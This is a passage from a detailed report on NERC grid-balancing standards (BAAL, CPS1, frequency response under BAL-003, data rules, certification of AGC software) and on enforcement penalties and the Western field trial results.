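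WECC's count of minutes fits the recomputed values. Over a twelve-month period, areas with a bias of up to 5 MW per 0.1 Hz had a BAAL tighter than their L10 in about 45 percent of minutes. The share was 17 percent for biases between 5 and 10, 3 percent between 10 and 20, and zero above 50. If the printed values were right, the area with a bias of 489 would have had a BAAL tighter than its L10 whenever frequency was about 0.02 Hz off, and the share for biases above 50 would be very unlikely to be zero.

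AGC systems usually cannot calculate or control ACE to within less than 1 MW, so one of WECC's complaints was that fractional limits are impractical. Its table wrongly gave the smallest area a BAAL of 0.5 MW at a frequency error of 0.02 Hz. The correct figure is 4.7 MW. That area's limit falls below 1 MW only when frequency is more than about 0.094 Hz off schedule, well past the Western trigger limit of 0.068 Hz.

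The broader complaint is valid because random changes in demand partly cancel when there are many customers. They grow roughly with the square root of an area's size, so a small area is noisier relative to its bias than a large one. L10 allowed for this, but the BAAL does not. In exchange, the BAAL bounds frequency even when all the areas err in the same direction at once, a case in which the reasoning behind L10 fails. Pooling regulation reserves does not ease the BAAL for a small area, but overlap regulation does, because the combined area has a single, larger limit.

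### Using the limit in the control room

An authority can calculate its BAAL from its own bias, the scheduled frequency and a frequency reading. It needs no data from its neighbours, and the only history it needs is a count of the minutes spent outside the limit. NERC presented this to FERC as a benefit of the new rule, since operators could see how they were performing against the limit and respond in real time. FERC estimated that each authority would need eight hours of an engineer's time to update its control software, at a cost of $522.

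Suppose frequency averages 59.97 Hz over a minute and the Eastern area with B = −100 has an ACE of −120 MW. Its BAAL is −97 MW, so it is 23 MW beyond the limit, and the count starts. The area can get back within the limit by adding 23 MW of generation. It will also be back within the limit if frequency rises above about 59.976 Hz, but that depends largely on what other areas do.

Half an hour is a long time for AGC. The simple integral controller described earlier, with a time constant of 100 seconds, would respond to an ACE of −120 MW by raising its correction 1.2 MW every second. It would call for the missing 23 MW in about 20 seconds, though the plants would take longer to deliver it. An area whose plants have room to adjust their output should therefore rarely break the 30-minute rule. The explanations that WECC collected for violations support this. Besides wind, they include coal units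 that responded slowly, thermal plants that could not keep up with the morning rise in demand, and generators already at minimum output when the area needed to go lower. These are failures of dispatch and reserves more than of the control algorithm, so avoiding BAAL violations depends partly on good planning.

Authorities in the Western trial had to calculate and monitor their BAAL. WECC encouraged but did not require them to make their AGC respond to it. AGC can do this by treating the BAAL as a deadband that changes with frequency. The program makes no correction while ACE is far inside the limit, and corrects more strongly as ACE approaches the limit or as the count of minutes rises. Plants then move less than they did under CPS2. The program needs a margin because the limit can tighten faster than a plant can ramp. A fall from 59.98 to 59.96 Hz halves this area's limit from 146 to 73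 MW. The program must also track CPS1, because every harmful minute inside the BAAL still counts in the CPS1 score.

Reliability coordinators also monitor this limit. In nonbinding guidance, NERC suggests that a coordinator call an authority that has been beyond its BAAL for more than 15 minutes, halfway to a violation, and find out why. If the problem persists or frequency moves further from schedule, the coordinator can check with other coordinators, then tell every area whose ACE is pushing frequency away from schedule to correct it, and finally check whether the interconnection has split apart and order emergency action.

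Some operators also keep a stricter tally than the standard requires. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic region, counts every minute beyond the BAAL, including those in excursions that end well within half an hour. RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2017) reports 177 such minutes in April 2017, down from 257 in March. PJM was therefore within its limit for 99.6 percent of April, still short of its target.

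## How is the response to a sudden loss of power judged?

When a large power plant trips, its area can lose hundreds of megawatts in an instant. Two NERC standards cover such events. BAL-003-2 requires every area to supply enough frequency response, which is the change in its output in the first seconds after a sudden loss. The response is measured within the first minute, and the score mostly reflects the action of governors and inverters, the power electronics that connect batteries, solar panels and many wind turbines to the grid. BAL-002-3 requires the area that lost the plant to restore its ACE within 15 minutes, which it does with AGC and the operators' reserves.

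### Fifteen minutes to recover

Suppose an area has an ACE of +10 MW and then loses a 300 MW plant. BAL-002-3 requires the area to bring ACE back to zero within 15 minutes. If ACE had been −20 MW before the trip, the area would only have to return to −20 MW, because the rule covers the sudden loss, while CPS1 and the BAAL cover any earlier shortfall.

The 15-minute deadline applies whatever the frequency. If the rest of the interconnection has a surplus, frequency can stay above 60 Hz even after the trip. The area's shortfall then earns it credit under CPS1, and the BAAL doesn't limit the shortfall, but the area must still recover within 15 minutes.

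Whether an area meets the deadline usually depends on how fast its plants can raise their output, rather than on its control algorithm. If the plants responded instantly, the integral controller described earlier, with a time constant of 100 seconds, would cut an ACE of −300 MW to −15 MW in five minutes. But if the available plants can together add only 15 MW per minute, they need 20 minutes to make up 300 MW, and the area misses the deadline however good its AGC is.

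BAL-002-2, the previous version, exempted areas from the deadline in certain emergencies. FERC objected in Order No. 835 (2017) and directed NERC to require an area seeking the exemption to obtain an extension. NERC explained in its petition for BAL-002-3 that the area must inform its reliability coordinator of the circumstances and provide a plan for restoring ACE, with a target time. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the rule changes from an outcome standard to management-based regulation when the area cannot reach the outcome.

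### What AGC can add or take away

Governors supply most frequency response, as FERC notes in Order No. 794, *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard* (2014). A poor frequency bias setting can make AGC withdraw the extra power governors supply, although the setting does not change how the governors themselves respond.

In the earlier example, an area sent an extra 50 MW to its neighbours when frequency fell by 0.05 Hz, and a bias of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz kept its ACE at zero. If the bias is only −60, its ACE is

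50 − 10 × (−60) × (−0.05) = 50 − 30 = +20 MW

AGC treats this as over-generation and starts to lower output by 20 MW. With the 100-second time constant, it withdraws about 6 MW on average between 20 and 52 seconds after the trip, the period that BAL-003-2 measures. With a bias of −140, ACE would be −20 MW and AGC would add about 6 MW instead. So an ordinary controller with a bias that is off by 40 percent changes the measured response by about an eighth. A fast controller that did not use frequency could do much more harm. With a time constant of 30 seconds and batteries that respond immediately, it would withdraw about 34 of the 50 MW.

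NERC's *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting*, the text of BAL-003-2, keeps the minimum described earlier for fixed bias settings and lets an area set its bias up to 25 percent above its measured response.

In the East, the frequency bias settings are large compared with the real response. NERC's *OY 2025 Frequency Bias Annual Calculations* (2025) gives their total as −4,714 MW per 0.1 Hz. The 2018 figure quoted earlier, a drop of 0.048 Hz for a loss of 1,000 MW, implies a natural response of only about 2,080 MW per 0.1 Hz. Unless the response has more than doubled since then, AGC across the East as a whole tends to reinforce frequency response.

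### From the interconnection's obligation to an area's score

BAL-003-1, which FERC approved in Order No. 794, was the first standard to set how much frequency response an area needed. The obligation took effect in April 2016, and FERC approved the current version, BAL-003-2, in July 2020.

The calculation starts with the interconnection as a whole:

obligation = (loss to withstand − load credit) / (10 × maximum frequency change)

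The loss to withstand is a large but credible loss of generation. The load credit, which only Texas has, covers customers who let the grid operator cut them off when frequency drops. The factor of 10 converts the result to MW per 0.1 Hz. Obligations and responses are negative in the standard because output rises when frequency falls, but the table below gives their absolute values. The inputs come from the standard, with 2017 as the base year, and the last column comes from NERC's *BAL-003-2 Frequency Response Obligation Allocation and Minimum Frequency Bias Settings* (2024).

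| Interconnection | Loss to withstand (MW) | Load credit (MW) | Maximum change (Hz) | Result of formula (MW per 0.1 Hz) | Obligation, December 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 3,209 | none | 0.420 | 764 | 923 |
| Western | 2,850 | none | 0.280 | 1,018 | 1,042 |
| ERCOT (Texas) | 2,750 | 1,209 | 0.405 | 381 | 455 |
| Quebec | 2,000 | none | 0.947 | 211 | 211 |

The standard lists a final target of 787 for the East, although its inputs give 764. NERC planned to lower the figure from 1,015 to that target in steps of 100, and to stop if the measured response fell by more than 10 percent. The 2025 values follow the 2024 edition of NERC's Frequency Response Annual Analysis, which revised the losses and the load credit. Texas's obligation rose by 15 percent in one year.

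NERC then divides the obligation among the areas:

area's obligation = interconnection's obligation × (area's generation + area's load) / (interconnection's generation + interconnection's load)

Generation and load are annual totals in megawatt-hours. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, had 22.68 percent of the Western total, which gave it an obligation of 236.3 MW per 0.1 Hz for 2025. Each of the two small wind areas that NaturEner founded had an obligation of 0.3 MW per 0.1 Hz. The formula does not depend on whether an area has plants that can respond, and areas with only load or only generation also receive a share.

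NERC, not the area, selects the events that count. An area must report on every event on the list unless its tie-line or frequency data were corrupt or its control-room computer was down. It may correct for certain things, such as an industrial customer's erratic demand, but it must then make the same correction for every event that year, so that it can't correct only when doing so improves its result. The area where the plant tripped separately adjusts for the lost output.

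For each event the area averages its net interchange and the frequency over two windows. The first covers roughly the 16 seconds before the event, and the second runs from about 20 to 52 seconds after it. Then

response = change in net interchange / (10 × change in frequency)

*Impact of BESS on WECC Frequency Events* (Miremadi, 2026), a CAISO slide presentation, works through one event. Frequency averaged 59.952 Hz before the event and 59.934 Hz in the later window, a drop of 0.018 Hz. At 236.3 MW per 0.1 Hz, CAISO was required to provide 42.5 MW. Its imports fell from 710.75 to 549 MW, so it delivered 161.75 MW, 3.8 times the requirement. In the standard's units, this response was about −899 MW per 0.1 Hz.

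A single result like this is noisy. The formula treats the whole change in interchange as frequency response, but customers, solar plants and AGC also change the interchange within a minute. CAISO's 162 MW is less than 0.4 percent of its peak demand. The frequency drop is also so small that an error of 0.002 Hz in measuring it would change the expected response by 11 percent. For one of the small wind areas, the expected response to the same drop was 0.05 MW, which is much smaller than ordinary fluctuations on a tie-line.

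To reduce this noise, the standard takes the median of an area's responses over the year, which runs from December to November. The area passes if the median is at least as large as its obligation. The standard grades any shortfall in steps of 15 percent of the obligation or 15 MW per 0.1 Hz, whichever is greater. The 15 MW step therefore applies to any area with an obligation below 100 MW per 0.1 Hz. Among the dozens of areas in the East and West, only PJM, MISO (the grid operator for much of the Midwest), CAISO and Alberta have obligations above 100. A small area that delivered no response would still be in the "lower" violation grade.

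### Why the median?

FERC was not sure that the median was the best choice, so in Order No. 794 it told NERC to compare the median with linear regression, which fits a straight line through all the events. The *Informational Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, submitted in June 2018 after the first scored year, reported the result.

NERC used the response of each whole interconnection as a benchmark. This is the megawatts lost divided by the drop in frequency, and it is not affected by tie-line errors. NERC then added up the areas' reported responses for each event. For the median method, it divided each sum by the benchmark and took the median of those ratios. For regression, it plotted the sums against the benchmark and measured the slope of a line through zero. A perfect method would give a median or slope of 1.

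| Interconnection | Median | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Western | 1.014 | 1.051 |
| ERCOT (Texas) | 0.993 | 0.990 |

The median came closer in all three, and NERC kept it. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers one year and the difference in Texas is negligible. NERC also tested the sum of the areas, where individual errors partly cancel, but the score applies to single areas, where that cancellation doesn't occur.

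Unlike passing CPS1 scores, passing medians don't ensure that the interconnection as a whole meets its target. For example, three equal areas could each deliver exactly their obligation in two of three events and nothing in the other, with a different area failing each time. Every area would have a median of 100 percent and pass, but the interconnection would receive only two thirds of the response it needed in every event.

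A median also ignores how bad the worst results are and in which events they occur. Suppose an area delivers 110 percent of its obligation in 13 events with a drop of 0.03 Hz, and 50 percent in 12 events with a drop of 0.06 Hz. It passes with a median of 110 percent. A regression of its megawatts on the frequency drop gives large events more weight and would give about 63 percent. The obligation exists because of large losses, so this is a real drawback of the median, which has to be weighed against its resistance to freak readings. The year's list has a few dozen events at most, too few to learn much about rare failures from either method.

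### Batteries and the later window

The stated aims of BAL-003-2 are to arrest a change in frequency and to support frequency until it returns to schedule. Miremadi objects that the score measures only the support. Batteries respond within a few seconds and help to stop the fall in frequency, but the second measurement window starts 20 seconds after the event, when much of their response is over.

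Miremadi compared how five Western areas that have inverter-based resources and eight that rely on thermal and hydroelectric plants responded to an event on 10 April 2025, counting seconds from when frequency left the governors' deadband. The figures are each group's added output, measured at the tie-lines.

| Seconds | Five inverter areas (MW) | Eight thermal and hydro areas (MW) |
|---|---|---|
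| 0 | 164 | 107 |
| 8 | 269 | 94 |
| 16 | 201 | 134 |
| 24 | 111 | 254 |
| 32 | 88 | 334 |
| 40 | 52 | 330 |
| 48 | 36 | 345 |
| 56 | 52 | 309 |

The inverter areas supplied about 60 percent of the combined response over the first 16 seconds, but about 20 percent between 20 and 52 seconds. Four of the five inverter areas fell short of the measure for that event, and all eight thermal and hydro areas met it. None of the four broke the rule, because only the yearly median counts, but an area with many such events would fail.

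Two explanations could fit the fading response. The battery may be following frequency accurately. With a 5 percent setting and a deadband of 0.036 Hz, a 1,000 MW battery adds about 21 MW at 59.90 Hz and nothing at 59.97 Hz. If frequency climbs back to 59.97 Hz within half a minute, the battery correctly stops, but the formula still calculates an expected response to the remaining 0.03 Hz. Slower plants get the credit because they are still delivering the power they started to add earlier. Or a plant controller or the area's AGC may be pulling the battery back while frequency is still low, which is the withdrawal that the bias setting is meant to discourage. Tie-line readings alone can't distinguish the two cases, so an investigator would need the frequency record and the output of individual batteries.

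The later window still matters, although Miremadi is right that the score leaves out how the fall in frequency is stopped. From 20 seconds onward, the 13 areas together sustained a response of about 360 to 430 MW, because thermal and hydro plants increased their output as the batteries faded. If all 13 had responded like the inverter areas, little of that response would have remained after 40 seconds, when AGC was only beginning to act.

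Batteries also affect which events count. NERC's selection criteria exclude events in which frequency returns to schedule within the 20-to-52-second window. As batteries stop more frequency drops early, fewer events qualify, and the excluded events include those in which the batteries performed best.

Texas RE, the regional entity for the Texas Interconnection, already tracks an arrest period covering the first six seconds after a loss of power. Frequency should stay at or above 59.3 Hz during this period after a loss of 2,750 MW. This indicator works for a whole interconnection, but scoring a single Western area over six seconds would be harder because AGC telemetry typically delivers only one to three readings in that time.

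### NERC's revision of the rule

The NERC team revising BAL-003 (Project 2017-01) discussed the subject before Miremadi's slides appeared. According to NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2017-01 Modifications to BAL-003* (2025), members at a 1 August meeting thought that batteries were improving frequency response but might create inequities between areas with and without them. They discussed whether the rule should address "over-performance" and noted that batteries aren't always available because they spend part of the day charging. They also said that the West lacked the data for an analysis.

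One area's over-performance can reduce another's measured response because of governor deadbands. If one area's batteries hold frequency at 59.97 Hz, frequency may stay within the deadbands of governors elsewhere, and those areas record little response. NERC's web page for *Project 2017-01 Modifications to BAL-003* lists among the project's aims that one area's over-performance should not worsen another's evaluation.

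The team decided to ask Western areas for voluntary data on events that had been excluded because frequency recovered too quickly, covering the four quarters up to May 2025. NERC's meeting notes show that on 22 August the team added a question about how much battery capacity was in service at the time. The survey closed on 29 October, according to the Texas RE presentation *Standards Subject to Future Enforcement* (Coyne, 2025).

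The team responded to the objection by collecting evidence and has not rejected the objection. In June 2025, NERC itself said that batteries can improve the first response to a disturbance, given proper requirements and incentives. Energy-Storage.news' *NERC report says BESS in ERCOT can improve primary frequency response* adds that batteries provided more than 70 percent of the response in megawatts in some Texas disturbances.

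The revision has been slow. Its first phase produced BAL-003-2. The second draft of the next version, BAL-003-3, went to a ballot that ended in June 2023. In July 2025 the team planned to post a third draft in late October, but by August it was aiming for the end of the year. NAESB, which writes business standards for the energy industry, lists the project in its *WEQ SRS Work Paper* among those that NERC's draft plan carries into 2026. In January 2026, Miremadi described the project as ongoing.

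Besides changing the measurement window, the proposals under discussion would together shift BAL-003 from judging an area's results towards prescribing how equipment must behave. According to NERC's notes, participants in a 25 July meeting considered tying the main requirement to the maximum frequency change, and the team now calls it a planning requirement. Another proposal would require operators to run all generators, including inverter-based ones, in a mode that responds to frequency. A third concerns governor settings, which Texas already regulates. NERC also expects to move reporting of the yearly measure from the standard to a separate data request.

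### Buying response from another area

An area without enough responsive plants can still meet its obligation by joining a frequency response sharing group, whose members add up their obligations and report their performance jointly, or by acquiring response from another area. NERC calls the second option transferred frequency response. Both areas enter the transfer as an adjustment on their forms, which improves the buyer's result and worsens the seller's by the same amount.

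In the first scored year, 11 of the 38 Western areas used a transfer for at least one event, and all 38 met their obligations. None of the 34 Eastern areas used a transfer, and two of them failed to meet their obligations. Those two were so small that their combined obligation was about 1 MW per 0.1 Hz or less. Their measured response had the wrong sign, which may well have been noise at that size.

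Trading frequency response between areas makes physical sense because, transmission limits aside, a megawatt supports frequency equally well wherever in the interconnection it comes from. An area with hydroelectric dams or batteries can often provide it more cheaply. Trading also can't hide a shortage across the interconnection in any single event, because each transfer subtracts from one area's result the same amount it adds to another's.

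However, buying response does not necessarily add any to the grid. The median Western area delivered about 235 percent of its obligation that year. A seller with such a surplus can transfer part of the response its governors would have supplied anyway, so the buyer passes even though no plant behaves differently. This does no harm while the total response is ample, and the payment gives the seller a reason to keep its plants responsive. But the buyer's passing score then reflects its contracts as well as its equipment, so judging how its own plants and AGC behaved after a loss requires the interchange readings from before the adjustment.

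## What do the rules check besides the scores, and what follows a failure?

Balancing authorities calculate their own CPS1 and BAAL scores from readings that their control systems collect, so NERC regulates the readings as well as the scores. Other rules cover the organisations and people that run AGC, the security of their computers and, in some regions, particular control settings.

### Rules for the readings

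NERC's *Balancing Authority Control*, the text of BAL-005-1, covers the equipment and procedures behind Reporting ACE.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Data collection | A design that takes readings at least every six seconds |
| Frequency meters | Accurate to 0.001 Hz and available 99.95 percent of each calendar year |
| System that calculates Reporting ACE | Available 99.5 percent of each calendar year |
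| Tie-line readings | The same source for both neighbours |
| Missing or invalid data | A warning flag that operators can see |
| No Reporting ACE for more than 30 minutes in a row | Notice to the reliability coordinator within 45 minutes of the start |

For the area with B = −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, an error of 0.001 Hz in the frequency reading shifts ACE by 1 MW. The availability limits allow about 4.4 hours a year without frequency metering and about 44 hours without a working ACE calculation. CPS1 doesn't limit how many minutes can be excluded, and the availability limits partly make up for this. In the scoring guide's year-long example, about 2 percent of the minutes are missing. If outages of the ACE system caused all of these gaps, the authority would violate BAL-005-1.

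An authority with neighbours must also have a procedure for finding and correcting errors in its readings. Comparing the readings with hourly energy meters on the tie-lines helps reveal errors. If the reading that feeds ACE is always 10 MW too high, its total for each hour will be 10 MWh higher than the meter's.

In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the six-second limit is technology-based and the error-finding procedure is management-based. But even in these rules, NERC has moved towards specifying outcomes. The previous version of the standard required a second, independent frequency meter that took over automatically when the first failed, while BAL-005-1 requires a level of availability and lets the authority decide how to achieve it.

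### Control settings in the West and Texas

WECC's *Automatic Time Error Correction* (regional standard BAL-004-WECC-02) requires each Western balancing authority to keep the time-error correction in service for all but 24 hours per calendar quarter. This rule determines part of the error signal, so a new AGC algorithm in the West has to work with the correction.

In Texas, BAL-001-TRE-2 regulates governors at individual plants. According to a March 2026 FERC notice in the Federal Register, the standard covers how generators configure their control-system software, and it applies to 309 generator owners, 220 generator operators and one balancing authority, ERCOT. ERCOT must identify the frequency events that count, calculate how each generating unit responded and report the results to the regulator. The standard thus prescribes governor settings and measures each unit's response, but it leaves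 ERCOT free to choose its AGC algorithm.

### Would a new AGC algorithm need approval?

None of the balancing standards requires an authority to disclose a new AGC algorithm or have it approved. NERC does require a review of remedial action schemes, which are automatic systems that, for example, disconnect generators or customers when they detect a particular fault on the grid. Under PRC-012-2, which the New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board lists as in force in the province, the owner must submit a new or functionally modified scheme to the reliability coordinator and resolve any reliability problems the review finds before the scheme enters service.

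For AGC, the nearest equivalent is certification of the organisation. NERC's rules require every balancing authority to be certified, and to be reviewed after material changes that may affect its real-time operations. MRO, the regional entity for much of the Midwest and central Canada, says in *Organization Certification* that the most common triggers for a review are replacing the control-room software, moving to another control centre and changing the area's boundaries.

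AGC usually runs inside the energy management system (EMS), the software operators use to monitor and control the grid. ReliabilityFirst's *Certification Notification & Preliminary Questionnaire* (2026), a form from the regional entity for the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic, counts an EMS change if the authority expects it to "materially affect" its cyber security perimeters or the operators' situational awareness tools, functionality or machine interfaces. MRO's *Review of Conditions* gives examples, including a complete replacement of the EMS and significant changes to the same vendor's software that materially affect functionality, user interface or security.

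A learned controller installed with a new EMS would therefore trigger the process. One that gives operators new screens or changes their tasks might too. New gains, a retrained neural network or a different control rule behind the same screens probably would not, although "functionality" is broad enough that this could be disputed. ReliabilityFirst's *Certification Annual Reminder to RF Entities 2025* (2024) tells companies to file the form even if they are unsure whether a change qualifies. Under the rules summarised in ReliabilityFirst's *Certification Reviews* (2021), the company must start the process, and the regional entity or NERC may also start it, though in practice only if they know about the change.

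The company uses the form to describe the EMS change, say whether the vendor is changing and supply the vendor's release notes. It also gives the dates of testing and of any parallel running of the old and new systems. The remaining EMS questions cover security, recovery plans and software patches. The company is not asked for the control rule, the training data or the results of control performance tests.

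After receiving the form, the regional entity and NERC decide whether to hold a full review or take a smaller step. MRO recommends getting in touch at least 180 days before the new system goes live. A full review includes a site visit and interviews with operators, and NERC then decides whether to continue the certification. Reviewers could ask about the algorithm, but the decision depends on whether the organisation can still do its job with the tools, procedures and training it has.

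Two further standards on the New Brunswick list are relevant to a change of algorithm. CIP-010-4 covers configuration changes to important control-room computers and requires the authority to approve and document its own software changes and check that they haven't weakened security. A new controller can pass this security check and still balance the area badly. PER-003-2 requires the operators on duty to hold NERC credentials, but there is no equivalent requirement for software.

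Regulators can also ask about an algorithm during an audit or investigation, and the authority must answer truthfully. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (February 2026) announced a NERC guide on how NERC and the regional entities assess companies' internal controls when they monitor compliance. They could examine, for example, an authority's procedure for testing a new AGC program.

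### How a violation comes to light

An authority calculates its CPS1 score every month and must show its calculations on request. Under BAL-001-2, NERC requires it to keep the data behind Reporting ACE, CPS1 and the BAAL in digital form for the current year and the three previous calendar years, recorded as often as it calculates ACE. At one set of readings every four seconds, that is nearly 7.9 million sets a year. An auditor can use them to recompute the score for any minute. The rule does not require the authority to keep the commands that AGC sent to the plants, so an auditor may be able to see that an area drifted off balance but not what AGC told the plants to do.

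Audits are generally about three years apart, according to the notice on the Texas standard. Between audits, regional entities can make spot checks, open investigations, follow up on complaints and ask companies to certify their own compliance. Companies can also report their own violations.

NERC grades violations of both measures by severity.

| Severity | Twelve-month CPS1 score | Consecutive minutes beyond the BAAL |
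|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95 to just under 100 percent | 31 to 45 |
| Moderate | 90 to just under 95 percent | 46 to 60 |
| High | 85 to just under 90 percent | 61 to 75 |
| Severe | Under 85 percent | More than 75 |

Any CPS1 score below 85 percent counts as severe, even though an area at 85 percent exceeds its allowed contribution to frequency error by only 15 percent.

According to FERC's *Guidance Order on Reliability Notices of Penalty* (2008), the regional entity next determines the penalty under authority delegated by NERC, and NERC files a notice of penalty with FERC. FERC can then take up the case within 30 days, on its own initiative or at the request of the penalised company.

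### Penalties for poor control

The law firm White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*, which summarize enforcement cases from 2009 to 2013, include one penalty for a failing CPS1 score. East Kentucky Power Cooperative reported twelve-month average scores below 100 percent for the periods ending in February through June 2008. SERC, the regional entity for the Southeast, fined it $90,000. The penalty covered only the period ending in June, because the earlier averages included data from before the standard became mandatory. The cooperative also had to score at least 110 percent every month until it fixed the problem.

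White & Case reports that the cause was a shortage of reserve capacity that responded to AGC, although East Kentucky had enough reserve capacity overall. SERC fined the cooperative another $25,000 for this shortage under a requirement in an older version of BAL-005. FERC has since approved retiring that requirement, effective January 2014, so under the current balancing standards a similar shortage would show up mainly in the scores.

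Auditors found in 2008 that Homestead, a small city in Florida, was not running AGC continuously, and it received a $5,000 penalty. Its demand was so steady that it could still stay within CPS1 and CPS2 by buying power every hour. The case shows why an outcome standard does not need to require continuous AGC, and NERC later deleted that requirement.

Failures to recover from a sudden loss have led to both large and small penalties. In February 2008, a short circuit caused PacifiCorp to lose about 2,800 MW of generation in and around Utah, and its ACE fell from +70 to −2,371 MW. White & Case reports that PacifiCorp took about 45 minutes to bring ACE back to zero, with help from other areas. When that help ended, ACE fell again, to −752 MW, and the company had to cut off customers to recover. PacifiCorp agreed to pay $3,925,000 for 23 violations.

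ISO New England, which runs the grid in six states, paid $5,000 for taking 23 minutes instead of 15 to recover from the loss of 1,372 MW in September 2010. The operator had recently replaced the system that sends dispatch instructions to power plants. The instructions were sound, but some plants could not fully follow them because they had not set up their equipment properly to receive them.

### Penalties for software and data faults

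Faults in AGC software, control modes and readings appear more often in the notes than failing scores do. If a settlement covered several violations, the amount below is the total for all of them.

| Company | Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Western authority, 2008 | Missed the 15-minute recovery deadline despite dispatching enough reserves; it had a software bug | $71,500 for nine violations |
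| Associated Electric Cooperative, 2008 | Main frequency meter failed for 20 hours while the automatic backup was out of service | $6,000 |
| Unnamed Western authority, 2009 | Software error left the time-error correction out of AGC for three months | $38,500 for several violations |
| Public Service Company of Colorado, reported in 2010 | AGC ran for 46 hours in a mode that ignores frequency | $50,000 for five violations |
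| MISO, 2011 | ACE included two retired tie-lines for a week, an average difference of 43 MW | None |
| KCPL Greater Missouri Operations, reported in 2012 | 27 of 47 remote terminals sent readings too slowly | None |

The 2009 software error comes closest to a faulty AGC algorithm. White & Case explains that the program minimised the wrong signal, an ACE without the time-error correction. As a result, the area accumulated inadvertent interchange.

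The Colorado fault is more worrying than its penalty suggests. Someone switched AGC to flat interchange control by mistake, and operators took 46 hours to notice. In that mode, AGC withdraws the extra power that governors send to a neighbour in trouble. According to White & Case, WECC considered the risk minimal because the company had little capacity to support frequency. But 46 hours is only about half a percent of a year, so the fault could have left the annual CPS1 score almost unchanged. The company broke an older rule that prescribed the control mode. Losing the time-error correction for more than 24 hours would also violate BAL-004-WECC-02.

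At the Missouri utility, correcting the slow readings raised the control score slightly, from 102 to 108 percent. A six-point error would hardly matter to an area that scores 160, but an area that reports 102 could be failing if the error inflated its score by that much.

People can also falsify the data. During a plant outage, an East Kentucky employee overwrote the figure for scheduled interchange so that ACE seemed to recover in 12 minutes when it had taken 23. The 470 MW loss was too small to count under the disturbance standard, so the 23-minute recovery would not have violated it. White & Case reports that the cooperative dismissed the employee, reported itself and paid $12,000.

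Bad data still causes violations. In its *Notice of Specified Penalty* (2025), the Market Surveillance Administrator fined the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), the province's balancing authority, $10,000 under Alberta's version of BAL-005-1. For about a week in mid-2023, the AESO's warning flags did not make it clear enough to operators that frequency data was missing and Reporting ACE was invalid.

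### Who is liable when software fails?

The balancing authority is liable for a breach even if an algorithm or vendor caused it. BAL-001-2 requires the authority to meet CPS1 and the BAAL, with no exception for defective software. A reserve sharing group can take over the CPS1 duty, and overlap regulation moves both duties to another balancing authority, but neither arrangement makes a software company responsible.

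The penalty cases are consistent with this. ISO New England paid a penalty for its slow recovery even though some generators had not prepared for the new dispatch system, and the Western authority paid one for the software error in its AGC. A contract might let an authority recover its losses from a vendor, but the authority is still responsible for the violation.

Companies are also responsible for their outside advisers. In October 2025, FERC approved a settlement in which the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power agreed to pay $350,000 over false answers in a 2020 audit by WECC. Staff had left out relevant material and claimed they couldn't find it. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, a consultant helped complete the answers even after warning that the omission might look like hiding information. The department neither admitted nor denied the violations.

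An authority that buys a neural network it cannot explain is therefore liable for the results on the same terms as one that uses proportional-integral control. Careful testing could still reduce a penalty, because regional entities often give credit for a good compliance programme, self-reporting and cooperation.

### Unchecked governors in Alberta

An investigation in Alberta found in July 2026 that measured results are of little use if nobody examines them. It concerned provincial rules for individual generators, which are separate from NERC's standards. These rules require generating units of 10 MW or more to have a governor free to respond to frequency, with a droop setting of 3 to 5 percent and a deadband of 0.036 Hz. The AESO must monitor compliance and refer suspected violations to the Market Surveillance Administrator, the province's electricity market watchdog.

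The Market Surveillance Administrator's *Report on Alberta Electric System Operator Primary Frequency Response Compliance Monitoring Practices* (2026) concluded that the AESO had not adequately monitored compliance with the rules between January 2020 and March 2025. Frequency left the deadband for at least 30 seconds on about 80 percent of days in that period. The AESO's records showed only two rounds of checks on individual units, one after an event in June 2020 and one in 2023. The second covered 26 of the 74 power plants and other assets subject to the rules.

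The AESO objected that counting every departure from the deadband overstated the number of events suitable for testing generators. This objection is reasonable for small deviations, which make noisy tests. But the watchdog also counted 19 events in which frequency was off by more than 0.2 Hz for at least 30 seconds, and the two rounds of checks covered seven events in total.

In the 2023 round, the AESO used a measure based on the Texas standard, which compares a unit's actual and expected responses. Staff were supposed to refer any unit with an average below 0.75, generally over at least four events, to the AESO's compliance group. They failed to refer 22 such units on that basis, including four with negative averages. The watchdog also found 64 instances from 2022 and 2023 that met the AESO's criteria for a suspected violation but never reached the watchdog.

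In the June 2020 event, weak governor response led to the disconnection of about 235 MW of customer demand. AESO staff decided not to treat the generators' performance as a compliance issue, partly because the industry had long struggled with the problem. The AESO's investigation of the event found that some plant-level controls interfered with governors and that AGC signals sometimes conflicted with the governors' response.

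The AESO told the watchdog that it could check governor settings against the models and test reports that owners submit, but it produced no record of having done so during the period. Some of the reports were also out of date, including one that was about two years overdue. The AESO has since changed its monitoring process, and the watchdog recommended that it keep the changes. In Texas, ERCOT must report every unit's performance to the regulator and keep the monthly reports for audit.

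## Have the balancing standards kept frequency steady?

NERC let volunteer areas operate under the BAAL for years before it replaced CPS2 across North America. In the Western part of this field trial, which was recorded in detail, frequency became less steady but stayed within its target.

### The Western field trial

The trial began on 1 March 2010. NERC excused participating areas from CPS2, but they still had to calculate and report their CPS2 scores. According to WECC's *NERC Reliability-Based Control Field Trial Draft Report* (2015), 21 areas joined at first and 27 eventually took part, representing about 90 percent of the load in the West.

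The participants capped the BAAL to protect transmission lines, and they changed the cap three times. It started at twice L10, the old CPS2 limit, and they raised it to four times L10 in November 2010. In April 2011 they raised it to 100 times L10, which in practice removed the cap. In March 2013 they returned it to four times L10.

| Year | One-minute frequency error (mHz) | 60-minute frequency error (mHz) | Manual time corrections | BAAL violations | Cap on ACE |
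|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10 | 5 | 74 | before the trial | before the trial |
| 2010 | 14 | 8 | 106 | not listed | 2, then 4 times L10 |
| 2011 | 15 | 10 | 160 | 23 | 4 times L10, none in practice from April |
| 2012 | 17 | 10 | 173 | 8 | none in practice |
| 2013 | 18 | 11 | 178 | 7 | 4 times L10 from March |

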